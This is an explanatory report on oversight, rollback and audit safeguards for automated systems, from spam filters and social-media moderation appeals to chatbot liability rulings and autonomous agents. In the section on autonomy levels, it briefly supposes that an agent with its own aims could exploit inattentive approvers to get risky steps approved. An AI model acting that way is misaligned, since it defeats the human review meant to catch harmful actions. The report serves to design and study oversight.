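# Oversight, undo and audit mechanisms for AI systems that take actions autonomously

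## Four kinds of automated system and three kinds of safeguard

Oversight, undo and audit mechanisms let people check what an automated system does, reverse its mistakes and find out afterwards what happened. Organisations have long needed them for simple software such as spam filters. They need them more for AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with little or no instruction between steps. An agent can run code, move files, send email or spend money, and may do so many times before anyone looks.

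How much checking a system needs depends partly on how it works. Rule-based filters, chatbots, assistants and autonomous agents differ in what they take in, how they interpret it, what they can change in the world and who makes the decision. These kinds overlap, and a change of settings can move a product from one to another.

### One email, four systems

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

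A rule-based filter reads the email as a string of characters, plus technical details such as the sender's address. It checks these against conditions a person wrote in advance, for example that any message containing the word "refund" goes to the billing folder. It does no interpreting beyond the match, so it also moves a message from a customer who writes that she does not want a refund. It can change only the message's location or label. Whoever wrote the rule made the decision, perhaps years earlier, and nobody makes a separate decision about this email.

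A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations. An employee pastes in the email and asks for a reply. The model can handle wording nobody foresaw, such as a complaint that never uses the word "refund". But it works only from the text it is given, so if the employee has not also pasted in the order, the draft may promise money the shop does not owe. The chatbot only puts words on the screen, and the employee decides whether to send them. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likewise states that a model can describe an action such as sending an email, but "only a tool can perform" it.

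OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates an assistant's data tools, which retrieve information, from its action tools, which change something in another system. The assistant uses a data tool to find the order and confirm the price. It then uses an action tool to prepare a $40 refund and stops at an approval prompt, a message that halts the work until a person, in this case the employee, allows or refuses one proposed action. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users of Claude can set each action to always allow, needs approval, or block. Someone might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

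An autonomous agent receives a goal, such as handling the day's customer emails under the shop's returns policy. It checks the order, compares the complaint with the policy, refunds the $40, writes to the customer and closes the case. People chose the goal, the tools and the policy, but the system chose each step, including the payment. Staff may not learn of the refund until the next day, if at all. The agent can use the same model and tools as the assistant, and an assistant becomes an agent when its owner turns off the approval prompts.

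### The agent loop

An agent does its work in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. With the refund in place of code, it runs like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt holds the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to act through other software. Here it is a request to look up the customer's order.
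3. Other software carries out the request.
4. The harness adds the result (one kettle, $40, delivered on Tuesday) to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now produce the next tool call, a payment of $40. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it, such as a note that the case is closed.

Unlike a fixed script, an agent can change its plan based on the results of its actions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. A script would stop at the error, but the agent may offer to fetch the company's expense policy to find the cap before it tries again.

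The loop also determines where a safeguard can go. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and a separate program executes it. Before that happens, a developer can have the request checked, refused or logged. The developer cannot always intervene at this point, because Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. For those tools, the developer's application usually receives the record of what ran only after it has run.

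Protection can also differ between tools within one agent. Codex confines its built-in tool for running commands to a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere fall outside that sandbox and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own limits. An agent may also make hundreds of tool calls before it returns a final message, which makes oversight harder. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so anyone who wants a full history has to keep a separate log.

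### Autonomy and capability

Ranking the four systems by capability does not rank them by autonomy. The filter is by far the least capable, yet it acts on every message without human approval. The chatbot may run on one of the best models and still be unable to move an email.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes autonomy a design decision. Its example of high autonomy is an agent that can do very little because its only tool is a calculator, but that runs all day in the background and processes calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools can do far more, but has low autonomy if it keeps returning to its user for feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*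 (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, adds the case of a system that has broad permissions but performs poorly on long tasks. Nothing in the software prevents an owner from granting a system more freedom than it can handle.

Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. Morris and colleagues, in a 2023 scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as general capability grows. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue for a practical link: the more independently an agent works, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its owner should limit what it can access to what the model handles reliably alone. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also blurs their own distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator would give an agent as much human help as it needs to pass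 a set of tasks, then assign an autonomy level based on the least help that sufficed. This measures what the agent can do alone, which is close to capability, and gives little information about how its developer has set it up. The two claims are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy is wise, while the developer or owner chooses how much the system gets. A safety assessment has to examine both the system's capability and the autonomy it has been given.

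### Review, undo and audit

In a review, a person or a program checks an action. This can happen before the action, as with an approval prompt; during the work, when someone watches and can interrupt; or afterwards, when a supervisor reads through the day's refunds. Only a check before a payment can prevent that payment. For such a check to work, the system must actually stop, and the reviewer must have the power to refuse and enough information to judge. An employee who sees only "Approve refund of $40?" can do little more than guess, but one who also sees the order, the photograph of the kettle and the returns policy can decide.

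Reviewers' limited time and attention restrict how many actions people can approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter than the review time, nobody can approve actions one by one. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends pausing an agent only for high-risk operations, setting a time limit for the reviewer's response and arranging cover for absent reviewers. Its stated reason is that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals".

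The reason for that warning is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, especially when the machine is usually right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may worsen problems with its human operator when the operator is still responsible for abnormal conditions. Anthropic reports a mild, everyday form of this bias in which users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts.

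Designers can reduce the demands on human reviewers by choosing when an agent pauses. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where work always stops at the same step, from escalation, where the agent stops only when it judges that it is unsure or outside its permitted scope. They describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first the design had an expert confirm each email before it was sent. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers removed that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to the expert. Escalation takes far less of people's time, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

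Undo happens after an action and takes two forms. Rollback returns a system to a state saved before the action. Compensation is a new action, such as a correction or a repayment, that offsets the effects of the original action without erasing it. An action is irreversible when neither is possible with the means available, or when no compensation would be acceptable.

Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, lets a shop cancel some card refunds for a short time after issuing them, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. After that, the shop has to charge the customer again for the same amount, which is compensation. A newer version of the help page calls the window "very short" and adds that shops must cancel card refunds through the Dashboard, Stripe's website for account holders. An agent that issues refunds through a direct software connection may therefore have no equivalent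 way to cancel them. A person has to notice the mistake and log in before the window closes. The email promising the customer the money is even harder to undo, because the shop can only follow it with an apology.

Undo depends on preparation. Someone must have saved a copy of the old state, or the other system must offer a way to reverse the change, and someone must spot the error while it can still be reversed. Safin and Balta recommend building in a delay from the start, a method they call write staging. The agent writes to a draft or pending record, and the change becomes official only when a person or system confirms it. If the entry is wrong, the shop discards the draft and the real record never changes. Write staging slows the work down, and it is possible only where the other system supports drafts or the owner can add a staging layer in front of it.

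Audit is the later examination of logs and other evidence to establish what happened and who was responsible. A log is a record, made at the time, of what a system did, when, and on whose authority. An auditor of the kettle case would want the customer's email, the tool calls in order, the version of the returns policy that applied that day, and the name of the person who allowed the agent to pay refunds. If a person approved the payment, the log should show that too. AWS recommends recording the time of each approval and the reviewer's identity. The software has to record these details as events happen, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later, and the record has to be stored where the agent cannot alter it.

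Safin and Balta point out that when one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent's errors are harder to attribute than errors in a person's direct decision, so the records have to continue after the handover. An audit can show that the agent has paid 300 similar claims from the same address, so the shop knows which payments to try to recover and which rule to change, but it cannot bring back the first $40.

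### Levels of automation and the roles of the user

Engineers began to grade the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous vehicles were not yet possible, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to gain some of the benefits through partial automation. They defined ten levels, from fully manual work to full autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed list that later researchers usually quote. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it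 decides everything and ignores the human.

Levels 5 and 6 differ little on paper, but the difference matters a lot in a shop. If an employee is at lunch, a refund has to wait for them at level 5 but goes through without them at level 6.

Similar scales followed for other machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces their development from the undersea study through the standard levels of driving automation to recent scales for AI. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers went on to apply it to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues also observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.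 The shop's filter, for example, is fully autonomous if its task is defined as moving emails into folders.

Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the role of the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they describe the same imaginary agent at every level, with the same model and the same tools for browsing, writing and running code. At each level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

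| Role of the user | Division of work | What the example agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user works |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads reports while the user analyses data |
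| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | Revises its plan after comments and checks its references with the user |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Requests passwords and seeks a yes or no on the format of the report |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | Delivers a finished report |

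In the refund example, the employee is an approver when using the assistant and close to an observer when using the autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the approver's role. Users may lose interest and approve actions without scrutiny, and an agent with its own aims could exploit that inattention to get risky steps approved. An agent may also be unable to tell reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

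That last difficulty points to the main omission in any scale of this kind. The user's role shows who approves an action, but not what happens if the action is wrong. A refund of $40 and a refund of $40,000 can both come from an agent whose user is an approver. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI's guide advises developers to pass high-risk decisions such as large refunds to a person, a rule based on the action rather than the user's role. Feng and colleagues themselves describe two agents at different levels that pose similar risks: one can earn money unaided, and the other can do so after a single click of approval.

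The role names don't have a fixed meaning either. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an observer can only read the logs or shut the agent down. Safin and Balta adapt the same five roles but let the observer intervene. A reader who learns that an agent runs at level 5 therefore still has to find out which controls the user has.

Several proposals add the missing information separately. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) rates a system's autonomy on one axis and the stakes of its field, such as aviation or biological design, on another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists five properties of a single action that should limit how far it is automated: how severe the harm would be, whether and how fast someone can reverse it, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could tamper with the inputs. The paper ranks reversibility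 first because being able to reverse an error limits the harm it does.

Safin and Balta distinguish whether a person must approve an action, which depends on how the developer designed the workflow, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself and how hard it would be to reverse in practice. They put payments and final submissions on a higher level than drafts and pending records. Their scheme covers an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard, almost without supervision. Because it cannot alter any official record, a mistake does little harm. The scheme also covers a system with very little autonomy that acts only when an official triggers it but can send a formal legal notice, so one careless click can do lasting harm.

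## Spam and moderation filters

A spam filter acts without approval but usually does little harm, because a person can reverse most of its mistakes by moving a message back to the inbox. Automated moderation on social media works similarly, but a wrong decision can silence people or cut off their income. The European Union has therefore given users legal rights to an explanation and an appeal.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

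Apache SpamAssassin is a free filter that many mail hosts run on their servers. Its developers supply a large set of rules, each testing for one feature of a message, such as a phrase in the text or a detail of the sending server. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the scores of all matching rules and declares the message spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0. Some rules subtract points. Egressif's technical guide *Spam filtering* gives the example of a valid DKIM signature, a cryptographic mark that ties a message to the domain it came from.

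Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle hears nothing for a day and writes again. She types the subject line in capitals, includes a large photograph and hardly any text, and sends the message through the mail server of the small firm where she works. The scores here are illustrative, because real scores depend on the filter's version and settings.

| Feature that a rule matches | Points |
|---|---|
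| Subject line in capitals ("REFUND NOW") | +1.6 |
| Large image with very little text | +2.1 |
| Sending server has no registered name | +1.3 |
| Wording resembles earlier spam | +0.9 |
| Valid DKIM signature | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **5.7** |

The total is above 5.0, so the filter marks her complaint as spam, although no single rule comes close to that threshold. With an ordinary subject line, the total would be 4.1 and the message would reach the inbox.

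The filter's operator can change the threshold. Apache SpamAssassin's manual, *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, calls the default "quite aggressive" and suited to a single user, and advises internet providers to set a higher one. At a threshold of 8.0 the kettle complaint would get through, but so would more spam. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate (the share of good mail blocked) and raises the miss rate (the share of spam let through). jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* plots both rates for an older version of the program. It recommends a threshold at which false alarms are much rarer than misses, since most people find a lost message far worse than an unwanted one.

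### Why the filter does not need prior approval

SpamAssassin only scores and labels messages, and the mail host decides what happens to them next. cPanel's *Spam Filters*, the settings page of a widely used hosting package, has options to tag the subject line, move the message to a separate spam folder, or delete it automatically. The folder is a form of quarantine, which holds a suspect item apart without destroying it. An employee who finds the complaint there can release it to the inbox, and the shop has lost only time. Requiring approval for each message would defeat the filter's purpose, because someone would have to read all the spam.

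The filter can also log the reasons for its decision in the message's header, the block of technical details that mail programs normally hide. The log line gives the total score, the threshold and the name of every rule that matched. An administrator who reads it can see that the photograph and the capitals added most of the score, and can adjust only those rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *user prefs.template*, a sample settings file, shows how to change the score of any rule or add a trusted sender to a "welcomelist".

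### Where these safeguards fail

Quarantine helps only if someone checks the spam folder. When a shop's filter quarantines a customer's message, the customer thinks the shop is ignoring her and the shop doesn't know she wrote, so neither has a reason to check. Many mail services also empty the folder automatically after some weeks, and then nobody can release the message. If the filter deletes messages immediately, nobody ever has the chance to release them. Refusing a message outright is slightly safer than silently deleting it, because the sender normally receives a failure notice and can telephone instead.

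Unnoticed mistakes can also cause new ones. SpamAssassin includes a Bayesian classifier, which estimates from the wording of earlier mail how likely a new message is to be spam. By default, it trains itself on messages that score very high or very low. A configuration guide on Apache SpamAssassin's wiki warns that spam that no rule catches can enter this training as an example of good mail. The guide's author prefers a stricter cut-off, so that the classifier learns from a message as good mail only if its score is negative.

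The rules also miss context. Capitals and a large image are common in advertising, but an angry customer might also write in capitals and attach a photograph of a broken kettle. An employee who forwards a fraudulent email to warn colleagues sends much the same words as the fraudster did. Lowering a rule's score fixes one such case but also lets through some spam that the rule used to catch.

### From mail to social media

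Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok check for far more than spam, and they rely heavily on automation. According to TikTok's latest EU disclosure, the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated means without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The total is hard to compare with earlier years. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, but some of the increase may come from a change in counting. The European Commission introduced a standard format for these reports from July 2025 because they had varied widely.

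A platform that keeps a copy of a removed post can restore it, much as a mail user releases a message, but the post may have missed its audience. If a shop's video advertising a weekend sale comes back on Monday, the shop has still lost the sales. Account suspensions do wider damage. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* describes unjust suspensions that cut people off from family and friends, and removals of vital health information.

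### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is separate from the EU AI Act, applies to online platforms whether or not they use AI. When a platform restricts a user's post or account, the DSA gives that user three main protections.

The first is a statement of reasons. Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, which law or term of service it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to contest the decision. According to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, platforms must also publish these statements in a public database, where outside researchers can audit them. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first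 half of 2025 on their own rules, not on reports of illegal content.

The user can then file a free internal complaint. Article 20, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse an unfounded decision without undue delay, give the user a reasoned reply and explain the other routes available. It also forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means and requires supervision by qualified staff. But it does not require anyone to study each case closely, and a moderator affected by automation bias may simply confirm the first decision.

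A user who still disagrees can turn to an independent out-of-court body. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven certified bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays whether or not it wins. They argue that this fee structure was meant to improve quality but now drives quantity, and they call for empirical research before the flaw becomes fatal.

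These bodies have little power over platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) notes that their decisions are not binding and that it is unclear how often platforms carry them out. The Dublin-based centre, one of the busiest of these bodies, cannot judge a removed post without seeing it, and platforms often fail to supply it. Over the year to September 2026, it requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google and received two. When a platform does not send the content, the centre decides in the user's favour by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes weekly messages from frustrated users who expected more than this procedural win.

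### What the reversal figures measure

Users win a substantial share of appeals. According to the European Commission, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems from when the EU's Digital Services Act took effect to February 2026, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

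The share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses can differ from its error rate across all removals, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wronged users appeal, along with 140 users whose posts did break the rules, and the platform judges every appeal correctly. It reverses 60 of 200 decisions, or 30%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The other 40 mistakes stay in place and do not appear in the appeal figures.

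The reversal rate can also fall because appealing is harder. If a confusing form led all but 10 of the wronged users to give up, while the same 140 others appealed, the platform would reverse only about 7% of appeals despite making as many mistakes as before. Regulators have taken the design of these forms seriously. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) summarises the Commission's preliminary findings on reporting and appeal mechanisms, and notes that companies face fines of up to 6% of global revenue. In December 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, averted a possible fine by committing to make it easier to report content in the EU. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvement superficial and lists unjustified account suspensions among the remaining problems.

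Meta publishes a figure closer to an error rate, called enforcement precision, which it defines as the share of all removals that were correct. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the end of the first half of 2026 averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in twelve was wrong. The false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts that are wrongly removed, can be much lower than the share of removals that are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one removal in ten was wrong, but that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, a rate below 0.1% can still mean a very large number of mistakes.

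Meta measures the precision of its own moderation, and an average can conceal a short rise in errors. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A faulty setting in an automated filter affects every post the filter checks, while a careless moderator's mistakes are limited to the posts that person reviews.

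According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 87% of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million. Reinstatements equaled 4.8% of removals, but this figure counts only mistakes that a further review caught.

Appeals Centre Europe has the highest recent reversal rate, having overturned 74% of the platform decisions it could examine in the year to September 2026, up from 59% in its previous report. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that, of 43,000 disputes, the centre initially assessed more than 19,600 as eligible and could examine the content in nearly 5,000. The 74% includes posts that platforms wrongly left online, so a high overturn rate can reflect too little removal as well as too much. The centre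 found rule breaches in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had not removed after a report.

### Learned classifiers and lost explanations

The centre's cases include satire that automated systems removed and homophobic abuse that they missed. Word matching is poor at telling such posts apart, which is one reason platforms have moved from hand-written rules to learned classifiers. People label many examples as acceptable or not, and a program learns from these labels to score new posts. The platform then removes posts that score above a chosen threshold.

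Meta is now adding large language models to its moderation. In one of its tests, they outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities, which scammers commonly do. Meta also credits language models with reducing the share of nudity and sexual content on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It plans to use less human review where automation works well and have people handle the most sensitive and difficult cases.

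More accurate filters are harder to explain. A sender can tell what to change if a SpamAssassin header names the rule for an image with little text, but learns only that the wording looked almost certain to be spam if the header names BAYES_99, a result of the Bayesian classifier. A large classifier combines millions of learned numbers, so it has no short list of matched rules to report. The platform can still name the policy it applied, such as the one on hate speech, but often cannot identify what in the post triggered the decision. A language model can write a fluent justification, but that justification may not describe what produced the decision.

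Platforms write their own entries in the DSA's public database, so the database does not solve this. X, formerly Twitter, stated in its entries that it relied only on manual moderation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation under the DSA, notes that researchers have found inconsistencies in that account.

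## Air Canada's chatbot

A chatbot only produces text, so its mistakes do harm when someone relies on them, whereas a spam filter can do harm on its own by hiding or deleting a message. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes, ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on its chatbot's mistake.

### The bereavement fare

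Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

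Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee explained whether Moffatt could claim it afterwards. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions, $794.98 out and $845.38 back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the return flight.

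Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the policy page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

### The defence and the ruling

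Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that its tariff (its conditions of carriage) protected it, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

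Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its policy page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no way to know which part was right, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without expecting the discount.

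The airline gave no reasons for its claim that it was not liable for the chatbot. Rivers took the claim to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada never supplied the relevant text.

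Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, because the calculation contains two $10 errors. It put the combined price of the tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the reduced outbound ticket at $474.23 instead of $464.23.

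### The customer as the last check

Unlike the shop's chatbot, whose drafts an employee could check before sending, Air Canada's answered customers directly, so only Moffatt could step in between the answer and the purchase. Moffatt could have stopped at any point, and even telephoned the airline, but had no reason to suspect the answer was wrong. People ask about a policy because they do not know it, so they are poorly placed to catch a mistake in the reply, especially since a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one.

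Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not show that a language model invented the policy. A chatbot with fixed, outdated replies could have made the same mistake. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Whether a chatbot uses fixed replies or a language model matters more for repairs than for liability. Staff can correct a fixed reply once, but a language model generates a new answer each time and may get the same question right one day and wrong the next.

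### Later rulings

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*), so its decision carries limited weight. A more senior court in Germany reached a similar conclusion on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. According to the judgment, when a user asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot said yes, although neither had completed the training for that title. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

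The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on these answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on what it produced. The judges compared the chatbot with software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the provider's own commercial conduct.

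Aesthetify also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges found no evidence for this. They thought many people particularly trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer errors than humans. The judges left open whether a company would also be liable if a user provoked a false answer with a loaded question.

The Hamm court prohibited the company from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June 2026.

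The two rulings rest on different grounds. Moffatt had to show carelessness, so a company in a similar case could argue that it had tested its chatbot properly. The German association sought an order to stop the false statements, not compensation, and the court treated them as the company's own conduct without requiring proof of carelessness. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot's statements however careful it was. Two cases are weak evidence of such a shift, and one of them can still be appealed.

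The law firm found no similar ruling in the United States. In 2025, California passed a law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the harm, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. New Zealand's Commerce Commission says existing consumer law covers the problem. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the regulator warned in November that a business can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer.

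A Chinese court, by contrast, found an AI provider not liable, though the facts differed. A user of a general AI app asked about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. It then generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, along with a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf, Sixth Tone reports. The January 2026 judgment is final, and Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the courts' approach as fault-based.

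The Hangzhou developer ran a general information service, whereas Air Canada and Aesthetify answered questions about their own business. The Chinese ruling therefore gives little support to a shop whose chatbot misstates the shop's returns policy. Even for general services, courts disagree. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that a search engine's AI-generated overviews are the operator's own content, which makes the operator directly liable for false statements in them about companies.

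The basic position for companies whose chatbots describe their own services has changed little since 2024, but a higher court and regulators now support it.

### Links and source texts

A company can reduce the risk from false answers by linking each answer to its source. Air Canada's chatbot did this, but the safeguard failed because it depended on Moffatt opening the page and noticing the contradiction. Showing the relevant policy sentence next to the answer would have made the conflict much easier to see.

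Accurate source texts do not guarantee accurate answers either. Aesthetify said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website texts and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that these contained no false claims about the directors. The website had at some point advertised specialist titles held by other doctors at the company, so the chatbot may have attributed those titles to the directors. A link to that page would have seemed to support the false answer.

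### Handover to staff

Staff can correct a chatbot's mistake if the customer reaches them and asks the right question. Moffatt spoke to an employee, but the recorded part of the conversation was about the size of the discount. The decision does not record whether the employee knew what the chatbot had written. A handover works better when the employee receives the whole conversation, because they can then spot mistakes the customer has not noticed.

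From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let chatbot users request a person through the website during business hours. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* explains that the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also disclose that the customer is dealing with a chatbot. Fines run up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

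The law should help customers who are stuck or dissatisfied. It does less for someone in Moffatt's position, because a customer who gets a clear and welcome answer has little reason to ask to speak to a person.

### Transcripts

Moffatt won largely because a screenshot preserved the chatbot's wording, including the 90-day period. The emails showed that Moffatt had followed the instructions and that an employee had admitted the problem. Moffatt's only evidence for the $380 fare was an account of a telephone call. Rivers accepted it because Air Canada was best placed to know the real fare and had offered no other figure.

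Customers should not have to rely on their own screenshots. A screenshot may cut off the question or an earlier part of the conversation, and asking the chatbot again may produce a different answer. A company's log can hold the full exchange, the time, the chatbot's version and any source passages it retrieved. The company can also search the log for other customers who received the same wrong answer, most of whom will never complain.

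### Correcting or honouring a promise

Once a company discovers that its chatbot gave a false answer, it has to fix the chatbot and decide what to do for customers who relied on the answer. Air Canada promised to update the chatbot, which could protect later customers, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets, and the airline offered him only the coupon. Honouring the answer would have been compensation in both the legal and the technical sense, and the tribunal in effect imposed that remedy.

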